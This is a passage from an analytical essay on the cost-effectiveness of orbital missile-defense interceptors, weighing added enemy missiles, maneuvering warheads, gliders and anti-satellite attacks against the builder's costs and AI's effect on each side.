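| Missile added | Extra interceptors | Cost at FPRI's prices | Cost at the cheapest prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Sarmat, intercepted up to 100 seconds after burnout | 78 | $335 million | $13 million |
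| Chinese missile at Hami | 248 | $1.07 billion | $43 million |
| Hypothetical fast-burning North Korean missile | 1,412 | $6.1 billion | $242 million |

Burn time explains most of the difference, so a rival can make each missile more expensive to stop by making it burn faster. Canavan and Teller concluded in 1990 that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin, but they gave the interceptors about 600 seconds to reach a Soviet SS-18 before it had released all its warheads. FPRI calculates that the SS-18's engines burn for only about 245 to 264 seconds. CBO figures quoted by TWZ imply a far higher cost than any in the Hami case. With two shots at each missile, they work out to 780 satellites per missile at $22 million each, or about $17 billion.

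China and Russia do not publish what their ICBMs cost. The American ground-based interceptor, also a large multi-stage rocket, is a rough stand-in. The Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* cites independent estimates of $90 million to $100 million for the newest version. ThePricer, a consumer price website and so weak evidence, lists China's DF-41 at $65 million to $90 million. Adding a $21 million silo to the higher American figure gives about $120 million, not counting the warhead.

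The table below divides the builder's cost at Hami by the rival's. The last column covers 20 years, in which the builder has to buy the satellites four times because they last only five years, while a missile can stay in its silo throughout. That column excludes maintenance on both sides.

| What becomes cheaper | Builder pays | Rival pays | Ratio at first | Ratio over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
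| Nothing | $1.07 billion | $120 million | 8.9 | 36 |
| Interceptors and launches | $43 million | $120 million | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Interceptors, launches and the rival's missile | $43 million | $24 million | 1.8 | 7.1 |

In the last row, the missile costs $3 million, the essay's forecast for a ground-based interceptor once AI does most of the design work, and the silo still costs $21 million. An ICBM might not get that cheap. But interceptors and ICBMs are both rockets with guidance computers, and a factory system that can make 100,000 of one cheaply can probably make the other cheaply too. The builder passes Nitze's test only in the middle row, where its prices collapse but the rival's don't, and even there it fails once it has to replace the satellites.

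The Heritage Foundation defended something like the middle row in the 1980s. It argued that computers, sensors and launches were getting cheaper, while ballistic missiles gained much less because they used mature technology. That was partly right, since cheaper launches don't make a missile in a silo any cheaper. AI is different because it could also reduce the labor that goes into mature products.

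To break even against a $24 million missile, the builder would have to put each interceptor in orbit for no more than about $97,000. Launch alone would cost $71,500 at $100 per kilogram. Over 20 years, the limit falls to about $24,000, which is less than the launch cost. So if AI makes missiles as cheap as the essay expects interceptors to become, the builder also needs lighter or longer-lasting satellites, or a much lower absentee ratio.

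For the rival, the expensive part would then be the silo. Most of the cost overrun in the American Sentinel missile program comes from civil engineering, because the Air Force decided that its 50-year-old silos were too decrepit to reuse, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northrop Checks Off Sentinel Milestones While Still Working on Program Restructure*. The magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say* reports that the new system also needs 24 launch centers and about 5,000 miles of fiber-optic cable. AI that only designs things would save little of this cost. To save more, the rival would need robots that dig and pour concrete, or missiles that don't need silos.

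### Missiles without warheads

Warhead production could slow the rival down more than missile production does. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and cites a Pentagon finding that production had slowed through 2024. It also estimates that China has made only about half of the warheads it will eventually assign to its silo-based DF-31B missiles. Warheads need plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI probably speeds up the production of those materials less than it speeds up design.

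But a boost-phase shield has to fire at a missile before anyone can know what is on board. FPRI lists cheap, unarmed ICBMs with crude guidance among the possible countermeasures to orbital interceptors. Such a missile is in effect a decoy for the boost phase, the one part of the flight in which light decoys don't work. It only has to look and fly like an armed missile for three minutes, and the shield's builder would still need 248 satellites to counter one launched from Hami.

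It is uncertain how cheap an unarmed missile could be. National Security Journal describes slides that put the price of a Chinese missile, the YKJ-1000, at about $99,000, partly because its heat-resistant coating uses civilian materials such as foamed concrete. The article discusses the missile as a threat to aircraft carriers, and an ICBM needs far more propellant, so the price is a poor guide to what an ICBM would cost. But it suggests that much of a missile's usual price comes from demanding specifications, which designers could relax for an unarmed missile.

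The builder's cost also depends on where the rival adds missiles. The builder sizes its fleet for the densest launch area, and the same satellites pass over everywhere else in the band of latitudes they cover. If the rival adds missiles 2,000 kilometers from Hami, different interceptors will be within reach of them, and the builder may not need more satellites. The figure of $1 billion per missile therefore applies only when the rival adds missiles near its largest field and launches them together with the rest.

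A rival with scattered missiles can time its launches to open a gap in the defense and fire through it. FPRI describes a tactic in which the silo field fires first and draws interceptors out of the fleet. Mobile launchers farther along the satellites' path then fire as the gap passes overhead. The defender can reduce the gap by spreading its satellites over several orbital tracks. AI would help both sides plan, since this mostly involves calculating where thousands of satellites will be.

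The cost comparison favors the builder more in midcourse, provided it can find the warheads. Kill vehicles can be very light. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* mentions an American program that studied kill vehicles weighing about 10 pounds. A nuclear warhead is much harder to shrink. If one weighs 300 kilograms, the builder could lift more than 60 of those kill vehicles for the same weight. In midcourse, adding warheads could therefore cost the rival more than stopping them costs the builder, and the contest depends mainly on whether the builder can tell warheads from decoys.

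### When both sides grow equally

If 5 percent of a rival's warheads get through the shield, a launch of 100 puts five on target. If AI makes everything cheaper and both sides build ten times as much, the shield may still stop 95 percent, but the rival can now launch 1,000 warheads and 50 will get through. A builder that cares only about the share it stops is no worse off, but a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage can't accept the loss of five cities, so it is much worse off.

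A simple model shows how much faster the builder has to grow. Let p be the chance that one interceptor hits and n the number of interceptors the builder fires at each warhead:

expected leakage = number of warheads × (1 − p)ⁿ

If each shot has an 80 percent chance of success (p) and the builder fires two at each warhead, 4 percent of warheads get through. Against 100 warheads, the builder needs 200 interceptors in reach, and 4 warheads get through. Against 1,000 warheads, with 2,000 interceptors in reach, 40 get through. To bring that back down to 4, the builder must fire three shots at some warheads and four at others, an average of about 3.6, which takes about 3,600 interceptors in reach. The builder therefore needs about 18 times as many interceptors in reach to offset a tenfold increase in the rival's warheads.

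That puts the builder at a disadvantage, but not a hopeless one, because each additional round of shots stops 80 percent of the warheads that would otherwise get through. Accuracy helps even more. If AI raised p from 80 to 95 percent, the better interceptors could make up for a tenfold increase in the rival's arsenal. Two shots at each of 1,000 warheads would let through 2.5, fewer than the 4 that got through from the original 100.

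The model leaves out warheads that the sensors fail to detect. If the sensors miss 1 percent of warheads, at least 10 out of 1,000 will get through, however many interceptors the builder fires. With a large enough arsenal, the rival can land the few hits it needs even if the shield rarely fails.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides increase their investments in the same proportion. They found that in some conflicts this growth first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. In a ground invasion, for example, a small defending army leaves gaps that an invader can break through, but a large enough army fills the whole front. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

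Their general model divides an attack into attack vectors, the separate ways in which it could succeed, such as points along a border. Each side covers each vector to some degree, up to a maximum. A local success function turns the two sides' coverage of a vector into the attacker's success there, and a global one combines the local results. Four conditions together are sufficient for OD-scaling, though not necessary:

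- **Local defense superiority:** when the defender covers a vector to the maximum, the attacker's success there is approximately zero.
- **Defensive saturation:** above some level of investment, the defender covers every vector to the maximum.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have non-negligible success on at least one vector, because its coverage there substantially exceeds the defender's.
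- **Aggregative success:** the attack as a whole achieves approximately nothing if success on every vector is approximately zero, and a non-negligible amount if success on at least one vector is non-negligible.

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied these conditions to a warship that defends itself with surface-to-air missiles. The vectors are the paths along which missiles could reach the ship. Three of the conditions hold, but they doubted the second. To saturate the defense, the ship would have to surround itself with a virtual wall of its own missiles, which would interfere with one another long before they covered every path. Their formula for the missiles that get through is the one above, multiplied by the chance that an unintercepted missile hits the ship. They concluded that missile defense probably shows "purely offensive scaling", in which equal growth on both sides always helps the attacker.

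Failing one of the conditions does not by itself prove this, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The conclusion also depends on the formula, which covers a single exchange of fire. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not examined this in depth.

An orbital shield's interceptors are hundreds of kilometers apart, so they are less likely than a warship's to collide or confuse one another. But each can be used only once, and the rival can always send another missile along the same path, so saturation still looks unattainable. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought saturation more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, partly because one drone could stop several attackers in turn. An orbital laser that could destroy one missile after another would have the same advantage. If AI made such lasers practical, it could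 change which side gains from growth.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat AI largely as a way to scale up what both sides already have. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites their result on missiles and adds that the balance between offense and defense may matter most when a technology nears its performance ceiling. Interceptors have such a ceiling because p cannot exceed 100 percent. As p approaches that limit, better AI can raise it only slightly, and the rival's best reply is to push it back down.

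### Warheads that leave the predicted path

An ordinary warhead only coasts once the engines stop, so the builder can track it for a short time, calculate where it will be several minutes later and send an interceptor there. A warhead that accelerates sideways ruins the prediction:

sideways shift = ½ × acceleration × time²

A warhead accelerating at 1 g (Earth's gravity) is 490 meters off its original path after 10 seconds and 49 kilometers off after 100 seconds.

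In space, the warhead needs a small rocket to manoeuvre. A 300-kilogram warhead could change its speed by 100 meters per second with about 10 kilograms of propellant, if the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometers per second. Ten minutes later it would be roughly 60 kilometers from where it would otherwise have been. It would then need a second burn to get back on course for its target. The propellant for that burn, the engine and the tanks add more weight, but the total penalty is still modest.

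A warhead should wait until the interceptor is close before maneuvering, because an early maneuver leaves the interceptor plenty of time to correct its course. Timing this requires luck or a sensor that can detect the approaching interceptor. Maneuvering also distinguishes the warhead from balloon decoys, because an empty balloon can't change course without its own engine.

FPRI describes a related arrangement, tested by Russia in 2017, in which each warhead has its own small vehicle. Normally, one vehicle carries all of a missile's warheads after the engines stop and releases them one at a time, so an interceptor that arrives late can still destroy those left on board. With individual vehicles, the warheads all separate at once, and a late interceptor can destroy at most one. Some analysts think China's new DF-61 works this way. The extra vehicles reduce the payload but would remove most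 of the 100 seconds that make the Sarmat look cheap to stop.

### Gliders

A hypersonic glide vehicle maneuvers in the upper atmosphere using lift instead of propellant. It rides a ballistic missile, separates around the end of the boost phase and glides toward its target much faster than sound. Russia's Avangard and China's DF-ZF are examples. Army Recognition's *Missile threats against the U.S. to quintuple by 2035* lists gliders, new silos and missiles with multiple warheads among the growing threats.

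Flying low keeps a glider hidden from ground radar for longer. The Earth's curvature limits a sea-level radar to a range of about 800 kilometers against an object 50 kilometers up, and a glider moving at 5 kilometers per second covers that distance in less than three minutes. The same radar could detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers from about 3,700 kilometers away. Midcourse interceptors built to collide with objects in space may also be unable to follow a glider into the atmosphere.

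Gliders are heavy, though. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says that a Sarmat can carry either 16 ordinary warheads or three Avangards. If the missile survives its boost phase, the better load depends on the rest of the shield:

| Share of ordinary warheads the later layers stop | Ordinary warheads that get through, out of 16 | Gliders that get through, out of 3, if none are stopped |
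|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 3 |
| 81% | 3 | 3 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 3 |

The essay guesses that a missile submarine would carry only three to five gliders, because a state planning retaliation wants to maximise damage. It acknowledges that this argument weakens if the shield is very strong. The table suggests that the argument then reverses, since against a shield that stops 95 percent of ordinary warheads, gliders are the better choice even if the shield's builder stops more than two-thirds of them.

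Boost-phase interception avoids this problem because a glider is still on top of its missile at that point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the orbital layer in CBO's design is meant to stop gliders as well as ICBMs. So gliders help a rival only if its missiles outnumber or outrun the orbital interceptors and survive their first three minutes.

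### What AI adds to the chase

AI could plan a glider's route around known defenses, vary it from one flight to the next and change it in flight. It can't give the glider more energy. Turning creates drag, and if L/D is the ratio of the glider's lift to its drag, then at best

speed after a turn = speed before × e^(−angle of turn in radians ÷ (L/D))

A glider with a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.5 loses at least 19 percent of its speed and about a third of its kinetic energy in a 30-degree turn. If it weaves all the way, it may fall short of its target. Good software can save the turns for when they most hinder the interceptor, so AI helps, but the glider's aerodynamics limit how much.

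The builder could train AI on past flights to predict where a glider will go next, but this works only if the rival's routes follow a pattern. The rival can avoid patterns by choosing routes at random, which takes no advanced AI. Even then, the builder can rule out routes the glider lacks the energy to fly and concentrate on those that end at something worth attacking.

AI could also shorten the time between a target's maneuver and the interceptor's response. If a target swerves at five times the acceleration of gravity, it moves about 25 meters in one second but only 25 centimeters in a tenth of a second. An interceptor that has to collide with a warhead can tolerate the smaller error much better. Software causes some of the delay, but so do the sensor, which needs time to collect enough light, and the thrusters. The interceptor must also be able to accelerate at least as hard as the target,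 which depends on its engines and fuel.

All of this assumes that the builder can keep watching. The United States is developing satellites called the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor to follow gliders throughout their flight. According to the essay, they should be fully operational by about 2027. AI is well suited to picking a dim moving object out of a warm background and passing its track from one satellite to the next. The weapon meant to shoot gliders down, the Glide Phase Interceptor, is still in development and is designed for ships, so defending a whole country with it would require many more launch sites. The essay argues that the United States could handle a few gliders even without AI. That seems plausible for three to five aimed at well-defended cities, but less so for dozens that could be aimed at any of the undefended ones.

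AI seems to help maneuvering warheads less than it helps the defense against them, because swerving at random takes little intelligence, while tracking and hitting a swerving object takes a great deal. But the rival needed less help to begin with, since it can make warheads maneuver by adding a few kilograms of propellant or putting fewer warheads on each missile.

### Weapons that avoid the shield

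An orbital shield can stop only weapons that pass within its reach. It closes the southern route, which has long worried American planners. Russia says the Sarmat can fly over the South Pole and approach the United States from the south, away from most US radars, but an interceptor above the launch site can hit the missile whichever way it turns. Submarines could use flatter trajectories, which shorten a missile's flight and keep it in the atmosphere longer, but these also reduce its range and expose it to more stress and heat.

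Cruise missiles stay in the atmosphere and fly like small aircraft, so interceptors designed for ballistic missiles can't stop them, and the builder needs a separate air defense. The Arms Control Association's *CBO Projects Skyrocketing Missile Defense Costs* describes an older study in which CBO doubted both that a nationwide defense against cruise missiles was feasible and that an adversary would choose them for a large attack. The second doubt depends on ballistic missiles getting through, and a working orbital shield would give a rival a strong reason to choose cruise missiles instead.

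*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes cruise missiles as a minor threat after a first strike. Most have limited range, so they depend on aircraft or submarines that the builder would already have tried to destroy, and ordinary air defenses can shoot down the slow ones. But Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile in development, would have almost unlimited range.

Russia has also built Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear weapon to an enemy's coast. The essay calls it the least credible of the threats because outsiders have not confirmed that it works, it can reach only coastal targets, and sonar could find it. Those are fair points, but many of the world's largest cities are on a coast. Poseidon would take almost two days to travel 8,000 kilometers, even at its claimed top speed of 100 knots. Late retaliation can still deter, but a slow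 weapon gives the shield's builder more time to hunt for it.

Because a rival needs only one open route to retaliate, a builder that wants to block every form of retaliation has to succeed at several different kinds of defense. AI could help it with sonar and air defense as well, but success in orbit does not carry over to the sea, and each new defense needs its own factories and testing.

### If a first strike destroys most of the missiles

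A country that builds a shield and strikes first can offset much of what its rival gains by adding missiles, because it may destroy most of them before launch.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* concludes that China should not currently expect any of its silos to survive an accurate American nuclear strike. Suppose, more cautiously, that one in ten survives. The rival then has to build ten missiles, at a cost of $1.2 billion, for each one that the shield will face. Countering that one missile at Hami costs the shield's builder $1.07 billion, so the builder's cost falls from 8.9 times the rival's to 0.9 times. The builder also has to pay for the warheads that destroy the other nine missiles and to keep replacing its satellites. Even so, extra silos are clearly a poor buy for a rival that expects to absorb a first strike.

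The rival can respond by launching before the strike arrives. Erickson (2025), drawing on a Pentagon report, writes that China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command center within three to four minutes. China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos. If the warning works, the builder must defend against missiles from the whole field at once, which takes 27,000 interceptors. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons from orbit, could arrive in less than 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. The size of the shield the builder needs may therefore depend on whether the rival has a few more minutes of warning.

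The rival can also put its added missiles on submarines. The builder would pay $2 billion to counter each added missile, at the essay's ratio of 10,000 interceptors per missile and its low price of $200,000 per interceptor in orbit.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic about the shield. The essay also says a submarine fires about one missile a minute. In that minute, a satellite in low orbit moves about 460 kilometers, and it crosses a circle with a radius of 665 kilometers in less than three minutes. Over a ten-minute salvo, perhaps five times as many interceptors pass through the circle as are in it at any one moment. A builder facing ten missiles over ten minutes might therefore manage with two or three interceptors in reach at a time instead of ten, although with little margin for misses. Two submarines firing together would cancel part of that reduction.

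One submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, for a maximum of 160 warheads. If the orbital layer stopped 95 percent of the missiles, an average of four to eight warheads from a fully loaded submarine would get through. A second layer that stopped 95 percent of those would reduce the average to less than one, but only if it could distinguish the warheads from their decoys and did not fail for the same reasons as the first.

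## Attacking the satellites

A rival can also disable some of the shield's satellites just before it launches its missiles. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists proposed attacking American interceptors in orbit with ground-launched missiles, high-power lasers, and space mines, which are satellites that wait near a target and explode. The Soviet "asymmetric response" to SDI combined such attacks with building more and better missiles. According to FPRI, senior Chinese diplomats and military specialists reportedly said that China would respond in the same way.

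### A gap that lasts a few minutes

The rival needs to disable only the satellites within reach of its silos when it launches. In the Hami case, with a release time of 30 seconds, the builder has 27,319 satellites in orbit but only about 110 within reach of the silos at any moment. Disabling those 110, or 0.4 percent of the fleet, would let all 110 missiles through the boost phase. Disabling 55 would let half through.

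The gap soon closes because other satellites keep arriving. At 7.6 kilometers per second, a satellite takes a little over two minutes on average to cross the circle from which it can reach the missiles. The American Physical Society estimates that orbital motion restores the coverage of such a constellation in about 200 seconds. If the rival can't launch everything at once, it also has to disable the satellites that arrive in the meantime:

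satellites to disable = satellites in reach × (1 + duration of the launch ÷ average crossing time)

With an average crossing time of 137 seconds, a launch lasting one minute requires disabling about 158 satellites, and one lasting ten minutes requires disabling about 590. The larger number is only 2 percent of the fleet, but five times as many as a simultaneous launch requires.

The rival also can't open a gap in advance and use it later. FPRI points out that the interceptors within reach of one place are unlikely to share an orbit, so losing them thins coverage elsewhere rather than leaving a large gap.

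The satellites whose interceptors can hit a missile at the end of a 190-second burn are roughly 1,400 kilometers away when it launches, rather than overhead, because an interceptor keeps its satellite's orbital speed when it fires. The rival has to disable these satellites as they approach and launch its missiles within the same few minutes. AI could help plan this, although ordinary software already predicts orbits well.

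### Missiles from the ground

A missile that only has to hit a satellite can be much smaller than the rocket that put the satellite in orbit. *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed 1990), a study from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that a rocket needs a speed of about 3.5 kilometers per second to climb to 500 kilometers, but about 9.7 to stay in orbit there. For the same payload, the rocket that reaches orbit weighs about seven times as much as the one that only climbs to that height. The ratio falls to about 3.4 if the missile has to fly 1,000 kilometers sideways to meet the satellites as they approach.

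Interceptors are especially exposed because they orbit so low. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It Would Take Thousands*, David Mosher of RAND and the physicist Laura Grego say that even short-range missiles can reach interceptors at that altitude.

Speed's cost-exchange ratio for opening a gap is

ratio = cost of a satellite ÷ (share of satellites in reach × cost of an anti-satellite missile)

The share of the fleet within reach matters because keeping one interceptor within reach of Hami requires 248 in orbit. Speed assumed a $2 million satellite, a $500,000 missile and 10 percent of the fleet within reach, which gives a cost ratio of 40. His 10 percent included interceptors that would arrive after a ballistic missile had begun releasing its warheads. Counting only those that could arrive during the boost phase, he put the share at 1 or 2 percent and the ratio between 200 and 400.

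In a war of attrition, the rival shoots down satellites wherever it likes over months or years, and the builder replaces them. The share in reach then drops out of the formula, and Speed's ratio falls to 4.

FPRI thinks the anti-satellite missiles China and Russia have developed probably cost much more than the ones Speed imagined. The table compares his price, about $1.2 million in today's money, with an invented price of $10 million. The satellite prices are the highest and lowest of the earlier estimates for a 715-kilogram interceptor.

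| Satellite in orbit | Anti-satellite missile | Ratio for opening a gap at Hami | Ratio in a war of attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.3 million | $1.2 million | 889 | 3.6 |
| $4.3 million | $10 million | 107 | 0.43 |
| $171,500 | $1.2 million | 35 | 0.14 |
| $171,500 | $10 million | 4.3 | 0.02 |

The ratios hold only if every missile hits. If half missed, each ratio would halve, but opening a gap would still favor the rival in every row. Attrition favors the builder in every row except the first.

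This explains an apparent disagreement between Speed and the US Space Force. Werner (2026) reports in *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* that Ron Lerch, a senior intelligence adviser there, thinks a multimillion-dollar missile costs too much to use against one satellite in a constellation of 1,000. That is true of a communications network, where another satellite can usually take over, but an interceptor on the far side of the world can't replace one that was about to reach Hami.

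An anti-satellite missile has much the same effect on the shield as an unarmed ICBM, since each uses up one interceptor within reach. If the builder fires an interceptor at the anti-satellite missile, that also uses one up. The rival can therefore buy whichever missile is cheaper.

AI could speed up the design of an anti-satellite missile's sensor and guidance, and could assign each missile a different satellite. It can't shorten the climb much. A rocket with barely enough speed to reach 500 kilometers takes more than five minutes to coast there, and one that leaves at 5 kilometers per second takes about two. The rival therefore has to fire these missiles before it launches its ICBMs, which gives the builder some warning. The Soviet scientists wanted very fast-burning motors so that American interceptors would have little time to hit the anti-satellite missiles on the way up.

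China and Russia have shown they can hit a satellite. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites in 2007 and has since turned the weapon it used into an operational system. Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite in 2021, leaving 1,500 trackable pieces of debris that endangered every country's spacecraft in low orbit, as well as Russia's own cosmonauts.

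### Satellites that approach other satellites

A weapon already in orbit beside its target can strike without a launch to give it away. But it loses the ground missile's cost advantage, because it has to reach orbital speed itself. It may also need a lot of propellant to reach a satellite whose orbit has a different tilt:

change in speed = 2 × orbital speed × sin(angle between the orbits ÷ 2)

Turning the weapon's orbit by 10 degrees takes a velocity change of 1.3 kilometers per second, which uses propellant equal to more than half of the weapon's empty weight. AI can find an efficient route and steer the final approach without a human pilot, but it can't reduce the propellant needed for a given velocity change. A rival can save some propellant by waiting weeks for certain orbits to drift into alignment.

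China and Russia have been practicing close approaches. From April to December 2024, three Chinese Shiyan-24C satellites repeatedly approached a fourth satellite, sometimes to within a kilometer, according to LeoLabs data that Werner cites. In March 2025 General Guetlein, then vice chief of the Space Force, called such maneuvers "dogfighting in space", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Shiyan‑28B and China’s Space “Dogfights”* (2025). The Space Force says that three satellites Russia launched in February 2025 also made approaches of under a kilometer. In May 2026 Russia used a lot of propellant to move four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses for intelligence.

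The tracking and guidance a satellite needs to service another one could also be used to ram it, according to The Space Review. In March 2026 a Chinese company launched a servicing satellite with a flexible robotic arm. China also probably tested refueling in orbit in the second half of 2025, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). Refueling would ease the propellant limit more than better software would.

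These operations have involved a handful of satellites, and attacking a large constellation this way would be far more expensive. To be ready at any moment, the rival would need a space mine beside every interceptor, which means 27,319 mines in the Hami case. Only if it chose the minute of its launch in advance would 110 be enough, placed beside the satellites due to pass at that minute. That might suit a planned attack, but a state retaliating for a surprise strike can't set its launch time in advance.

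Interceptors are more flexible weapons than mines because they don't have to follow their targets. The American Physical Society says space-based interceptors could reach satellites in any orbit, including those 36,000 kilometers up.

### Lasers, microwaves and jamming

A laser on the ground can temporarily blind a satellite's sensor or damage it permanently. Russia has deployed a mobile laser called Peresvet with five of its missile divisions to hide their movements from observation satellites, and China has several laser weapons on the ground. FPRI says Russia and China could easily turn these lasers on interceptors or on the satellites that warn of launches. The Space Force expects that China could have lasers by the late 2020s that can damage a satellite's structure.

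Lasers cost little to fire, but the American Physical Society cites an estimate of about $100 million each to buy the 60-kilowatt-class lasers that the US Navy is putting on ships. If a laser has to stay pointed at a satellite to keep it dazzled, the rival needs one for each of the 110 satellites in reach of Hami. If ten seconds of light could instead ruin a sensor permanently, eight well-placed lasers could ruin the sensors on all 110 satellites as they pass. Those lasers would cost about $800 million, compared with $118 billion for the builder's fleet. Nobody has shown publicly that a 60-kilowatt laser can ruin a sensor that quickly.

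AI could help a laser correct for atmospheric blurring and choose the best order of targets. The laser's power and mirrors limit its range, and clouds can block it. The defense's builder can fit the interceptors with filters or shutters, but a closed shutter also stops an interceptor from seeing the missile.

High-power microwaves, which can disrupt or damage electronics, pass through clouds more easily than lasers do. Lerch described a recent Chinese paper on a ground-based microwave weapon for attacking satellites. He thinks such a weapon would work better than missiles against large constellations because it can fire many times.

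Jamming is even cheaper. A jammer drowns out the signal meant for a satellite. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer 500 kilometers below a satellite needs only a sixteenth of the power of a ground station 2,000 kilometers away to match its signal at the receiver. The builder can avoid much of this by sending orders from satellite to satellite with narrow laser beams, which are very hard to jam from the ground.

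The effect of jamming also depends on how independent the interceptors are. In the Brilliant Pebbles design that GAO described in 1992, a person had to enable the interceptors, which could then choose their own targets. A rival could stop them by blocking the enabling command, but jamming would do much less once they had received it. AI that makes interceptors more independent therefore protects them from jamming, but it also requires their operators to trust the software more.

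Militaries have far more experience jamming satellites than destroying them. The Secure World Foundation found that states are using only non-destructive means against satellites in current wars. China and Russia are also working together on ways to disrupt constellations such as Starlink, according to *Advanced Capabilities Needed to Counter China-Russia Space Weapon Cooperation* (2026), an article in Forum, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's military magazine.

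### Cyberattacks and nuclear explosions

With most weapons, the rival has to pay more to disable more satellites. A cyberattack costs about the same whether it disables ten satellites or ten thousand, if they all run the same software.

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disrupted the American company Viasat's satellite network by disabling tens of thousands of customers' modems, without touching the satellite itself. The Secure World Foundation's report also covers major breaches of the European Space Agency's computers, and the possibility of attacking satellites through open-source software, which anyone can read and many organizations reuse.

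AI probably speeds up cyberattacks more than any other attack on the shield, since finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it take no factory or rocket. But the rival still needs access. A military constellation need not connect to the internet, so the rival might have to corrupt a supplier's software or recruit an insider, which can take years. The rival also can't rehearse the attack on the real fleet without revealing it, and the builder may fix the flaw before the rival needs it.

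AI also helps the builder, who can use it to search the complete source code for flaws before launch, while the rival may have to work from fragments. But the rival needs to find only one serious flaw that the builder missed.

A nuclear explosion in space could also disable many satellites at once. US officials say Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, and Lerch estimates that setting one off could immediately affect at least a third of all satellites. FPRI thinks the special anti-satellite weapons North Korea announced as a goal in February 2026 might include a nuclear-armed missile, since a nuclear weapon doesn't need the precise guidance that a collision requires.

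The explosion's direct heat and radiation would destroy few well-protected interceptors. Speed calculated that a 200-kiloton warhead would destroy a hardened satellite only within 11 kilometers, and the satellites in the Hami fleet would be more than 100 kilometers apart on average. The explosion would endanger electronics over a wider area. An electromagnetic pulse could damage satellites within line of sight, and electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would keep irradiating others on every orbit. Several satellites failed in the weeks and months after the American Starfish Prime test of 1962, a 1.4-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers.

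Slow damage of that kind would wear down a constellation but might not open a gap soon enough for a missile launch. It would also harm the rival's own satellites and those of neutral countries. This is a strong reason not to do it in peacetime, but it would matter little to a state that has just suffered a nuclear attack.

AI adds little to a nuclear attack on the satellites, because Russia and China already have the warheads and rockets. It doesn't help the country building the defense much either, since protection comes mostly from shielding and radiation-resistant electronics, which add weight and cost to every satellite. The defense system might also set off a nuclear explosion itself. The American Physical Society notes that a warhead can be designed to explode when an interceptor hits its missile, and that the flash could blind the sensors guiding the other interceptors.

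### How the builder can protect its satellites

The United States is already spending heavily on this problem. The president's 2027 budget request includes $71 billion for the Space Force, $22 billion of it for "space control", or security in space, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. That is more than the $17.5 billion the Pentagon requested that year to build Golden Dome. The $22 billion covers all American satellites. The Atlantic Council also notes that CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate leaves out the cost of defending the interceptors.

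AI is well suited to spotting threats. It can compare the movements of thousands of objects with their usual behavior, notice a satellite that has begun to follow another, and detect the brief exhaust of a small rocket. But the builder must then respond to the threat, and most responses need hardware.

A satellite can try to dodge an anti-satellite missile. Speed gives the example of a homing vehicle, the part of the missile that steers into the target, carrying half its own weight in propellant. It could change its speed by 1.2 kilometers per second and so shift its path by 120 kilometers in 100 seconds. To match this, a satellite would also need about half its weight in propellant, which is about 350 kilograms for a 715-kilogram satellite, compared with about 7 kilograms for a 15-kilogram homing vehicle. Launching the satellite's extra propellant costs $1.5 million at today's prices, or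 $35,000 at $100 per kilogram. The satellite would need a second burn to return to its old orbit, and the two burns together take more propellant than the satellite weighs.

Small, unpredictable maneuvers use much less fuel than large ones, and AI could plan them so that the fleet keeps its spacing. They would let a satellite evade a missile aimed at a point calculated an hour earlier, but not one that gets updates from a ground radar, so their value depends on whether the rival still has working radars.

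The builder could also release decoys around its satellites, which the rival would have to tell apart from the real ones. Speed estimated that if both sides spent the same amount, the builder would need about 110 light decoys per satellite for half of the interceptors in reach to survive. He also thought a rival that isn't in a hurry could cheaply counter the decoys by firing a harmless rocket, waiting for the satellite to release them, and watching which objects air resistance slowed down.

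Escort satellites armed with small rockets have the same geometric problem as the interceptors. The rival chooses which satellites to attack, so the builder would need escorts for all of them. Speed found that the escorts' weight alone would put the builder at a disadvantage of about 100 to 1 when the rival was opening a gap. The Secure World Foundation reports growing interest in "bodyguard" satellites, but they make more sense for protecting a few expensive satellites than thousands of cheap ones.

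Gregory Canavan, one of the two physicists behind the fleet-size model, was less pessimistic than Speed. He agreed that Brilliant Pebbles and sensor satellites were the most at risk in the near term, but judged in *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* that the available countermeasures made anti-satellite missiles less of a threat. Cheap launches strengthen that view, because propellant and decoys now cost the builder much less than in 1990.

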